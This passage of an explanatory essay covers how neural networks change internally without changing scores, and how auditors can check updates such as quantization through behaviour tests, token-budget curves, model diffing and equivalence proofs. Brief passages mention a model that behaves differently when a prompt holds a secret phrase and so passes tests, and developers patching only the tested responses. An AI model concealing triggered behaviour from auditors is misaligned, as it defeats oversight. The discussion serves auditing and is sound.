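RLVR changes how often a language model answers correctly, so its effects show up in test scores. Further training can also rearrange a network's weights while its test results stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a network for longer and reports that its behaviour is unchanged. The report could mean any of three things:

- Same function: the network gives the same output as before on every possible input.
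- Same tested outputs: it gives the same output as before on every input the developer tried.
- Same score: it gets the same share of the test right, though perhaps on different questions.

Two networks that compute the same function must give the same outputs on a test, and therefore get the same score, but the reverse doesn't hold. Two networks that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may disagree on 20 of them, and even if they agree on all 100, they may disagree on every other input.

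Dietterich's claim about LEX covers every integral. A similar claim about a network would have to cover every input, so testing a sample can't establish it. His definition of symbol-level learning also requires performance to improve, so changes that leave a network's performance the same don't count.

### The same function with different weights

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit with one input *x*, no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3·relu(2*x*) to the next layer. This is 3 × 10 = 30 when *x* is 5, and 0 when *x* is −5.

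If the incoming weight changes to 6 and the outgoing weight to 1, the contribution becomes 1·relu(6*x*), which is again 30 when *x* is 5 and 0 when *x* is −5. Both expressions equal 6*x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise, so they agree on every input.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's function unchanged. This is because relu(α*z*) = α·relu(*z*). Since α can be any positive number, infinitely many sets of weights give the same function. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged, as *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes.

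Tests of the network's outputs can't detect these changes, except through tiny rounding errors. The changes don't count as learning because they neither improve the answers nor reduce the number of calculations needed.

A standard network of fixed size does the same number of calculations whatever its weights are, so training can't make a single pass faster the way it made LEX faster. A language model can still save time by needing fewer tokens or attempts. But if a network gives its answer in one pass, its performance can improve only if its outputs improve. More time would not have changed the earlier outputs, so by Dietterich's test of computational closure, a network that starts giving correct answers has gained knowledge. Such a network therefore can't do strict symbol-level learning unless the observer counts something besides speed and correct answers as performance.

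Two networks with the same function may also learn differently. Suppose both versions of the unit receive *x* = 1, so both output 6, and the target output is lower. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. If one step subtracts 0.01 times that effect, the first version's weights change from 2 and 3 to 1.97 and 2.98, and its output falls to 5.87. The second version's weights change from 6 and 1 to 5.99 and 0.94, and its output falls to 5.63, so the two versions no longer compute the same function.

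Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero. Its penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 2² + 3² = 13 in one version and 6² + 1² = 37 in the other. Weight decay therefore favours the first pair of weights, even though both pairs produce the same outputs.

### Grokking

Weight decay can also turn a network that has memorised its training examples into one that has a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap round at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

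The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the held-out pairs, as if it had memorised a table of answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, which researchers call grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds by examining its weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the sines and cosines of two angles to get those of their sum. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The cosine is largest, at 1, for the right answer.

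On a single circle, the nearest wrong answers have a cosine of 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network uses five circles, each with a different value of *w*. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others, so the right answer is easier to distinguish when the network adds the scores.

Once the researchers knew this method, they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. They used the network's loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. In one check, they removed the five circles' contribution from the outputs and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing it raises the loss a lot if the network relies on the circles, but only a little if it relies on memorised answers. In another check, they kept only the circles' contribution and measured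 the loss.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on held-out pairs | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | The network memorises and doesn't use the circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | The network relies more and more on the circles |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | The memorised solution disappears |

Neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much for 8,000 epochs, although the network was switching from memorised answers to a general method for answering the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which continues to act after all the training answers are right. The general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar form of regularisation.

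On the training pairs, the network's implementation changed but its performance didn't improve, because its answers were already correct and each still took one pass. Its performance across all 12,769 pairs improved a great deal. The early network would have given the same wrong answers however long it ran, so grokking changed its knowledge. If the specification is to add any two numbers from 0 to 112, the network failed to meet it before grokking and met it almost perfectly afterwards.

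In Dietterich's terms, grokking is more like ID3's learning than LEX's. The training pairs don't determine the answers to the other pairs, since a table with arbitrary answers for those pairs would fit the training data equally well. ID3 generalises because it favours small trees, and this network generalises because its training favours small weights.

The internal checks showed the new method before the held-out score did, but only in hindsight. Researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally. Someone watching the first training run would not have known which five circles to look for. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

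The same review reports later support for the weight decay explanation. In 2023, Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one that weight decay favours because it is more efficient. They correctly predicted two other effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it continues training on far fewer examples. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops partway.

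Researchers have also looked for grokking in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that the benchmark performance of a model called OLMoE surged long after its loss on particular training texts had levelled off. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies a similar delay in learning grammar. These cases are harder to interpret than modular addition, because a language model keeps receiving new text. A late improvement may come from that text rather than from a change in how the model handles text it had already memorised.

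### Answering from the prompt or from memory

Training can also make a network less general while its training accuracy stays at 100%. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed one other character.

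Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer every training prompt correctly in two ways. It could find a matching character in the prompt and copy its label, which researchers call in-context learning. It could also store every character's label in its weights and ignore the prompt, which they call in-weights learning.

To separate them, the researchers used prompts unlike those in training. Some contained two characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so a network could beat 50% only by reading the labels in the prompt. Others left out the character to be labeled, so the network had to remember its label from training.

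The networks first became good at using the prompt, then gradually lost this ability, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings did not reveal this decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. The ability also faded in networks of other sizes and when the researchers replaced the images with a language model's numerical representations of words.

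Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with a simpler, two-layer network and only two labelled images in each prompt. They used four kinds of test prompt. In the table, X has the label 24 in training and Y has 25, and the network must label another image of X.

| Prompt | Labelled images | What the answer shows |
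|---|---|---|
| Training | X is 24, Y is 25 | Both methods give 24 |
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | Only a network that uses the prompt can reliably give 0 |
| Character and label missing | Two other characters with their usual labels | Only a network that answers from memory alone can reliably give 24 |
| Label present, character missing | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | A network that remembers X's label can give 24 |
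| Labels swapped | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 comes from the prompt, 24 from memory |

The networks did little better than chance when the prompt contained neither the character nor its label. But when the right label appeared beside the wrong character, the final network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It had learned a hybrid method. It remembered which label belonged to a character but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

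The hybrid method and ordinary in-context learning were both present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. During this period, the networks' answers to prompts with swapped labels gradually changed from the label in the prompt to the remembered one.

Most of the internal change was in the first layer. Early on, this layer attached information about each image to the label that followed it, so the second layer could find the label beside the matching character and copy it. Later the first layer stopped doing this, and the second layer copied the remembered label instead. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, their behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training. The two methods therefore shared a copying mechanism but competed for the first layer.

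Whether performance improved depends on the measure. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy on training prompts was already 100%, but the loss still fell. If the probability of the right label rises from 99% to 99.9%, for example, the loss falls from about 0.01 to 0.001 while the most likely answer stays the same. This makes no difference to a user who always takes that answer, but a user who samples answers according to their probabilities will get fewer wrong ones on average.

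The 2023 paper suggests that memory eventually replaces in-context learning because matching one drawing to another is never exact. The 2025 experiments support this explanation, because in-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact image that the network had to label.

Over all possible prompts, the networks' knowledge changed. The early network could use labels that it had never seen with a character. The late network had lost that ability, but it could find a character's usual label beside the wrong character, which the early network couldn't do. Because each could answer questions that the other couldn't, the change would be a shift under Dietterich's 1986 definition and wouldn't count as knowledge-level learning, though it would count under his later test. The lost ability could matter to someone who gives a word a new meaning in a prompt and expects the model to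 use it.

The shift requires training data that a network can memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) points out that memorisation is impossible if every prompt has its own rule for assigning labels, because its training run would then contain 200,000 × 2,048, or about 410 million, different rules. The 2023 researchers also prevented the loss of in-context learning, at least for as long as they trained, by using L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights much like weight decay. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the loss in those models.

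### Two methods for one sum

Separately trained networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. They concluded that some networks used a method they called Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described, and others used a method they called Pizza.

On an ordinary clock face, the Clock method adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles, 300° and 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza method instead finds the midpoint between the points for 10 and 3. The midpoints for 11 and 2, and for 12 and 1, lie on the same line through the centre, because these pairs also add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

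The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it was 32.8% accurate. With three circles it was 91.4% accurate, and the full network was 100% accurate.

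There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs, so researchers can test them all. Both kinds of network choose the right answer for every pair, which makes them the same function if "output" means the chosen answer. The scores they give to the possible answers are different:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock score for the right answer is always 1, while the Pizza score for it depends on the distance between the two inputs. If "output" includes these scores, the networks compute different functions.

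Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the networks use two methods. They grouped all the units that belonged to the same circle and examined their combined activity, instead of studying units one at a time. The Clock and Pizza examples that Zhong and colleagues had released both showed the flat disc of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. The two types were also similar across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

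The disagreement is partly about how different two mechanisms must be to count as different methods. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs. The result was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network. The later study shows that the two have much more in common than this contrast suggests, but not that they are identical. If the later study is right, the description of how the grokking network combines two angles also needs correcting.

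Networks may also use other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume a particular wave-like response in each unit, so their argument may not cover the other 66%.

The Clock and Pizza networks were equally accurate, and nobody trained one kind into the other, so this is not a case of learning. As with Dietterich's monkeys, the same knowledge-level description fits both kinds, namely that the network can add any two numbers modulo 59.

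### Representational drift

A single network can also keep changing after its performance has levelled off. Neuroscientists first noticed this in animals, whose neurons may respond differently to the same place or smell after several weeks although the animals' behaviour stays the same. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) define representational drift, which they also describe as "plasticity without learning", as a change in how a brain or network represents a task without a change in its performance. The changes must accumulate, so temporary fluctuations don't count.

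Training itself can cause drift in artificial networks. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a simple network that continues training after it has reached the lowest possible loss. Many sets of weights give this loss, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 6. Each training step uses only some of the data, so it moves the weights in a partly random direction. Later steps correct moves that raise the loss but not moves to another set of weights with the same loss, so the weights gradually drift from where they started. The network's representation of an input drifts more slowly if that input appears more often.

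*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that processed handwritten digits. The digits' representations approximately rotated between two points in training. A rotation changes how individual units respond but preserves the distances between representations, so later layers can still tell the digits apart if their weights change to match. Task-irrelevant inputs also affected how fast the representations drifted.

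Most such studies train a network on one task. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) instead studied image classifiers and other networks trained on a sequence of tasks, measuring how they represented a fixed set of inputs after each task. Learning a new task may make a network worse at an old one, in which case van der Veldt and colleagues would call the change in representation forgetting rather than drift.

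A network can keep the same score while making different mistakes, so an unchanged score does not show that only the implementation has drifted. In their formal definition, van der Veldt and colleagues require the outputs themselves to stay the same, which is stricter than requiring equal performance.

Drift by definition does not improve performance, so it can't be symbol-level learning. But van der Veldt and colleagues mention that drifting among equally good sets of weights may lead a network to a set that better tolerates small changes. An observer who counted this tolerance as performance could say that the network had improved without changing any of its answers.

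## Auditing a system that has changed only in its implementation

Companies often replace a working model with a version that should give the same answers but be cheaper to run. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. Quantization usually involves no new training, so it is meant to achieve what Dietterich called correctness-preserving program improvement. An auditor who approved the original model has to check whether the new version achieves this. The auditor can repeat the old tests, measure how much computation each version needs, compare what happens inside the two models, or try to prove that they always give the same output.

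### Repeating the old tests

A new version can match the original's accuracy and still give different answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit language models with versions produced by six quantization methods. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which the paper calls flips. Only one of the six methods, which kept 8 bits per weight, caused very few flips.

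The gains nearly match the losses, which is surprising because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. Compression disturbs the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, which are more often wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a model with 70 billion weights had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

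Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes 5% of the right answers, so the model loses 30. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those 60 changes produce the right answer, so the model gains 30. It still scores 600, although 60 answers have switched between right and wrong and another 30 have changed from one wrong option to another.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if people will use the model for a task much like the benchmark. But both the researchers and a GPT-4 judge found that the compressed models with many flips also wrote worse replies in conversations.

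Accuracy scores alone put only loose limits on how far two versions agree. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that two versions with 60% accuracy may both be right on anything from 20% to 60% of the questions. The minimum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, because the two sets of right answers must overlap by at least that much. In one of their tests, a model scored 52% before and after 6-bit quantization, yet both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions. But that test has two options per question, so 52% is close to chance, and two unrelated models with that score would both be right on about 0.52 × 0.52 = 27%. Both versions may have been mostly guessing, in which case the original model had little knowledge that quantization could destroy.

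An unchanged average can also hide harm to particular groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some groups and fell by as much as 14.1% for others.

Before blaming an update for changed answers, an auditor needs to know how many answers change without one. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this for two models that choose from a fixed set of options, such as a list of things a bank customer might want. They ran the same 2,400 decisions under different conditions and counted how many came out differently. In the table, an engine is the software that runs the model, and a batch is a group of requests that the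 engine processes together.

| What the researchers changed | Changed decisions, 9-billion-weight model | Changed decisions, 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted the llama.cpp engine | 0 | 0 |
| Restarted the vLLM engine, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restarted the vLLM engine, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
| Switched engines, 16-bit weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Raised the batch size from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
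| Quantized to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The 4-bit versions changed far more decisions than anything else. One 8-bit version of the larger model changed 25 decisions, which is hard to distinguish from the 22 that changed when the researchers restarted a 4-bit model with identical settings. An auditor who found 20 changed decisions after an update would therefore need to restart and retest the old version before drawing any conclusion.

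One 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer answers right than the original on the full set of 31,275 questions. However, 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can use how far they have moved to estimate how many choices have changed. A suitable measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If a model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and its compressed copy gives them 55% and 45%, the total variation is 0.05. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.02 means about 2% of the choices changed. The ratio was lower for two of the models on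 computer code.

Compression reports usually give KL divergence rather than total variation. Felicio found that KL divergence is less reliable for comparing reports based on different models and texts. In 11% of such comparisons, it gave the better score to the compression method that changed more choices, compared with 1% for total variation.

A customer may not know whether a provider has changed its model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's service, then tests whether both sets of responses could plausibly come from the same distribution. This test can detect a shift in probabilities even when the most likely answer stays the same.

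All these tests can miss rare changes. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that if none of 2,400 decisions changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 per million. That limit applies only to inputs like those tested, so a model that behaves differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase could still pass.

An auditor looking for more changes after quantization can use a small margin as a warning sign. Changes are harder to locate after version updates in general. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies the questions an old version got right and a new one gets wrong.

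### Measuring success at different budgets

A test that allows one attempt per question can miss a large change in the number of tokens an attempt uses. Suppose an update cuts the length of an attempt from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 and leaves its chance of success the same. A million tokens are then enough for 1,000 attempts instead of 100. If each attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success rises from 9.5% to 63%. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, and neither has its pass@k for any number of attempts. The shorter attempts matter most to users who can easily recognise a success, such as someone trying to break into a computer network.

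An auditor can find such changes by measuring the budget-limited description introduced earlier, which gives the problems a system solves within each budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, did this for up to 12 recent models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran each model several times on every task with a large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The success rate for a given budget is the share of runs that had succeeded within it, so one set of runs produces the whole curve of success rate against budget.

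Other evaluations used much the same method. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets to completed runs by security agents, which are models that use software tools to attack or defend computers. Success on a set of attack tasks rose with the budget, but on a set of defence tasks the runs that used the most did not always score best. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens and found that success rose much more slowly after about 150,000. These simulations assume that an agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. But an agent that knew it had few tokens left might skip some checks or submit an answer sooner.

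How much a larger token budget helps depends heavily on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the average success rate rose by 11.7 percentage points, with large differences between models. On a set of programming tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

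AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can affect a headline result. It estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If an update made such a model use a twentieth as many tokens and changed nothing else, its result at 2.5 million tokens would therefore rise from about 2 hours to 14.

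An auditor can distinguish a model that only needs fewer tokens from one with new abilities by comparing the share of tasks each solves across the full range of token limits. In the table's invented example, the original model never solves more than 45% of the tasks, however many tokens it gets.

| Budget (tokens) | Original | Ten times cheaper, same abilities | Same cost, new abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
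| 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 million | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| 100 million | 45% | 45% | 60% |

At any token budget, the more efficient version does as well as the original would with ten times as many tokens, and both level off at 45%. An auditor who tested only at 1 million tokens would mistakenly conclude that the more efficient version had new abilities and that the version that really had them was unchanged.

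The comparison works only if the largest token budget is high enough for the curves to level off. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. This also affects how they explain progress between generations of models. They credit a newer model with greater "reach" if it solves more tasks in at least two of five runs, and they found greater reach on all six sets of tasks in this analysis. But if an older model needs 80 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 40 million, a budget of 50 million will make the newer model appear to have greater reach when it only needs fewer tokens.

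Matching curves, like matching accuracy scores, can hide flips between success and failure on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The auditor should therefore also compare results task by task.

According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents improve quickly at the start of a long run but eventually do worse than if they had used the same number of tokens on independent attempts. An auditor who tests only long runs may therefore underestimate what a model that takes less compute to run can do with many short ones.

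### Comparing what happens inside

An auditor who has both sets of weights can look for differences that the tests did not trigger. Researchers call this model diffing. They compare activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. Comparing the weights number by number is of little use, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

One tool for this is a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations with a shared list of features. An auditor can use it as follows:

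1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations of one layer in each at every token.
2. Train the crosscoder to reconstruct both sets of activations. Each feature has one strength at each token and two directions, one for each model.
3. Allow only a few features to be active at a time, which encourages each one to represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a refusal.
4. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If both are long, the models share the feature. If the old model's direction is close to zero, the feature seems to be new.
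5. Read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label.
6. Add the feature's direction to a model's activations while it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts.

Suppose feature *j* has strength *s*ⱼ at some token, and its directions in the old and new models are *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ. The crosscoder approximates the old model's activations as the sum of *s*ⱼ*u*ⱼ over all features, and the new model's as the sum of *s*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. Both sums use the same strengths, so any difference between the models has to appear in the directions or in what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

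The method needs a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison, set the crosscoder to use about 200 features per token, and had another language model write the labels. It compared models from different developers, so the two models don't need the same design.

A crosscoder can show a difference between two models where none exists. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how the training penalty that keeps most features inactive can shrink one model's direction for a feature to zero even though that model uses the feature. An auditor would then conclude that the update had introduced a concept the old model already had.

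It can also overlook a real difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders have difficulty when further training has changed only a narrow range of behaviour. It introduces a version that prioritises directions that differ between the two models. In tests on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts, this version found features that caused the altered behaviour. Methods that do not use such learned features did equally well. Unlike the researchers in these tests, an auditor may not know whether or how a model has changed.

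Quantization slightly changes many weights, so an answer with a small margin may flip even though every feature is still in place. A list of features wouldn't show this, or how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer. Model diffing therefore can't replace the behaviour tests or the budget curves.

Even a perfect record of the activations might not reveal which algorithm a model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and each part could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed a causal test, in which researchers change a network's internal state and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

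A simple logical function shows how this can happen. "Exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The first method uses the intermediate results "A or B" and "A and B", while the second uses "A without B" and "B without A". A network with enough internal units might contain all four intermediate results, and what a researcher finds inside it would then fit both methods.

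Larger networks might allow fewer alternative explanations, and requiring an explanation to meet several criteria at once will also reduce the number. The result means that an auditor who finds the old algorithm in an updatedVersion can't conclude from this alone that the new version uses only that algorithm. If the auditor finds a different algorithm, the method may still be unchanged, because the old version might have fitted the same description. The dispute over the Clock and Pizza networks illustrates this difficulty.

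### Proving that two networks agree

An auditor who wants certainty about every input needs a proof, but no method can always supply one for computer programs in general. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any two programs give the same answers. For any program *M*, we could write a new version of LEX that runs *M* first, discards its output, and then solves the integral as before. The new version gives the same answers as the old one if *M* finishes, and never answers if *M* runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

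Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do. No program can therefore decide, for every program it is given, whether that program computes the same function as the approved version.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular pairs of programs. A programmer can prove that selection sort and the naive sorting program give the same output for every list of distinct numbers. A designer can also make an update easy to prove safe. If learned heuristics may only reorder a breadth-first search, for example, the same proof holds for any heuristics.

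A neural network that calculates its output in one pass always finishes, so Turing's obstacle doesn't apply to it. If its inputs are numbers of limited precision, it also has a finite number of possible inputs. Researchers could test every input to the modular addition networks. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ versions, which is far too many to test.

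Instead of testing inputs one at a time, verification programs search for an input on which two networks' outputs differ. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) writes both networks as logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to find such an input. If the solver finds one, the auditor has a counterexample to inspect. If it shows that none exists, the networks are equivalent.

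The earlier comparison of 3·relu(2*x*) with relu(6*x*) was a small proof of equivalence. It needed only two cases, one for positive *x* and one for all other values.

Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so every additional unit can double the number of cases. Two networks with 50 units each have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Solvers can often rule out many of these at once, but not always. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that checking whether two networks always stay within a fixed distance of each other is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

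Compressed networks rarely compute exactly the same function as the original, so researchers have defined weaker forms of equivalence. One allows the outputs to differ by a small amount. Suppose compression changes 3·relu(2*x*) to 3·relu(1.9*x*), and the auditor accepts a difference of up to 0.5. For inputs from 0 to 1, the outputs differ by at most 0.3, so the networks are equivalent in this sense. At *x* = 2 the difference is 0.6, so they are not equivalent for inputs from 0 to 2.

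Another definition of equivalence requires only that both networks give the highest score to the same option on every input. *CEG4N* (2022) applies it to a network and its quantized version. This definition rules out every flip for a classifier that always chooses its top option, but it isn't enough for a language model that samples from its probabilities.

A proof can also cover a limited set of inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of replacing an image classifier with a smaller and faster one. If the two classifiers had to give the same label to every possible image, they would have to agree even on patterns of random dots that no camera will produce. A more practical requirement is that they agree on a chosen set of photographs and on all slightly brighter or darker versions of them. This still covers far more images than anybody could test, but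 it leaves out new photographs.

Teuber and colleagues built a verifier that compares an original network with a compressed one. It sometimes did better than earlier tools at proving equivalence and at finding counterexamples. But the number of cases to check grows too quickly for such proofs to be realistic for a language model with billions of weights.

A proof about a network's weights also omits some of what an auditor needs to know. If it treats the calculations as exact, it doesn't cover the rounding differences that changed some decisions when Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same model. It doesn't cover speed either, so two systems with provably identical outputs may differ greatly in how many problems they solve in an hour.

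### How much access auditors need

These checks require different kinds of access. Anyone who can prompt a system can repeat behaviour tests, and can also draw budget curves if the provider reports how many tokens each attempt used. Measuring total variation requires the model's probabilities, training a crosscoder requires its activations, and proving equivalence requires its weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send prompts and read responses. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested it. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access and limited background information.

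One argument for giving auditors white-box access is that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its responses alone. Auditors who see only the responses have to guess which prompts matter, so they tend to miss failures that standard tests don't trigger. With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures systematically. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability it had stopped showing comes back.

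Black-box tests also cover the whole system at once. If an update leaves a model unchanged but adds a filter that blocks certain responses, the auditor may not be able to tell which part changed. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's responses to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box access than Casper and colleagues do. It argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because this provides evidence about the audited system itself and shows how it would behave in practice. Black-box tests also work whatever the system's internal design, and they avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it disagrees with them mainly about emphasis.

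For an update meant only to make a system more efficient, black-box tests can measure what most users will notice: which answers changed and how much time or money each one takes. They can't establish that nothing else changed. White-box access makes a hidden change easier to find, but the work on identifying algorithms suggests that it won't rule one out either. Outside-the-box access may be the most useful addition. It can show an auditor, more directly than any set of prompts, that the update also included new training data, which would make the developer's description of it as a speed-up incomplete.

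### Whether a speed-up requires a new assessment

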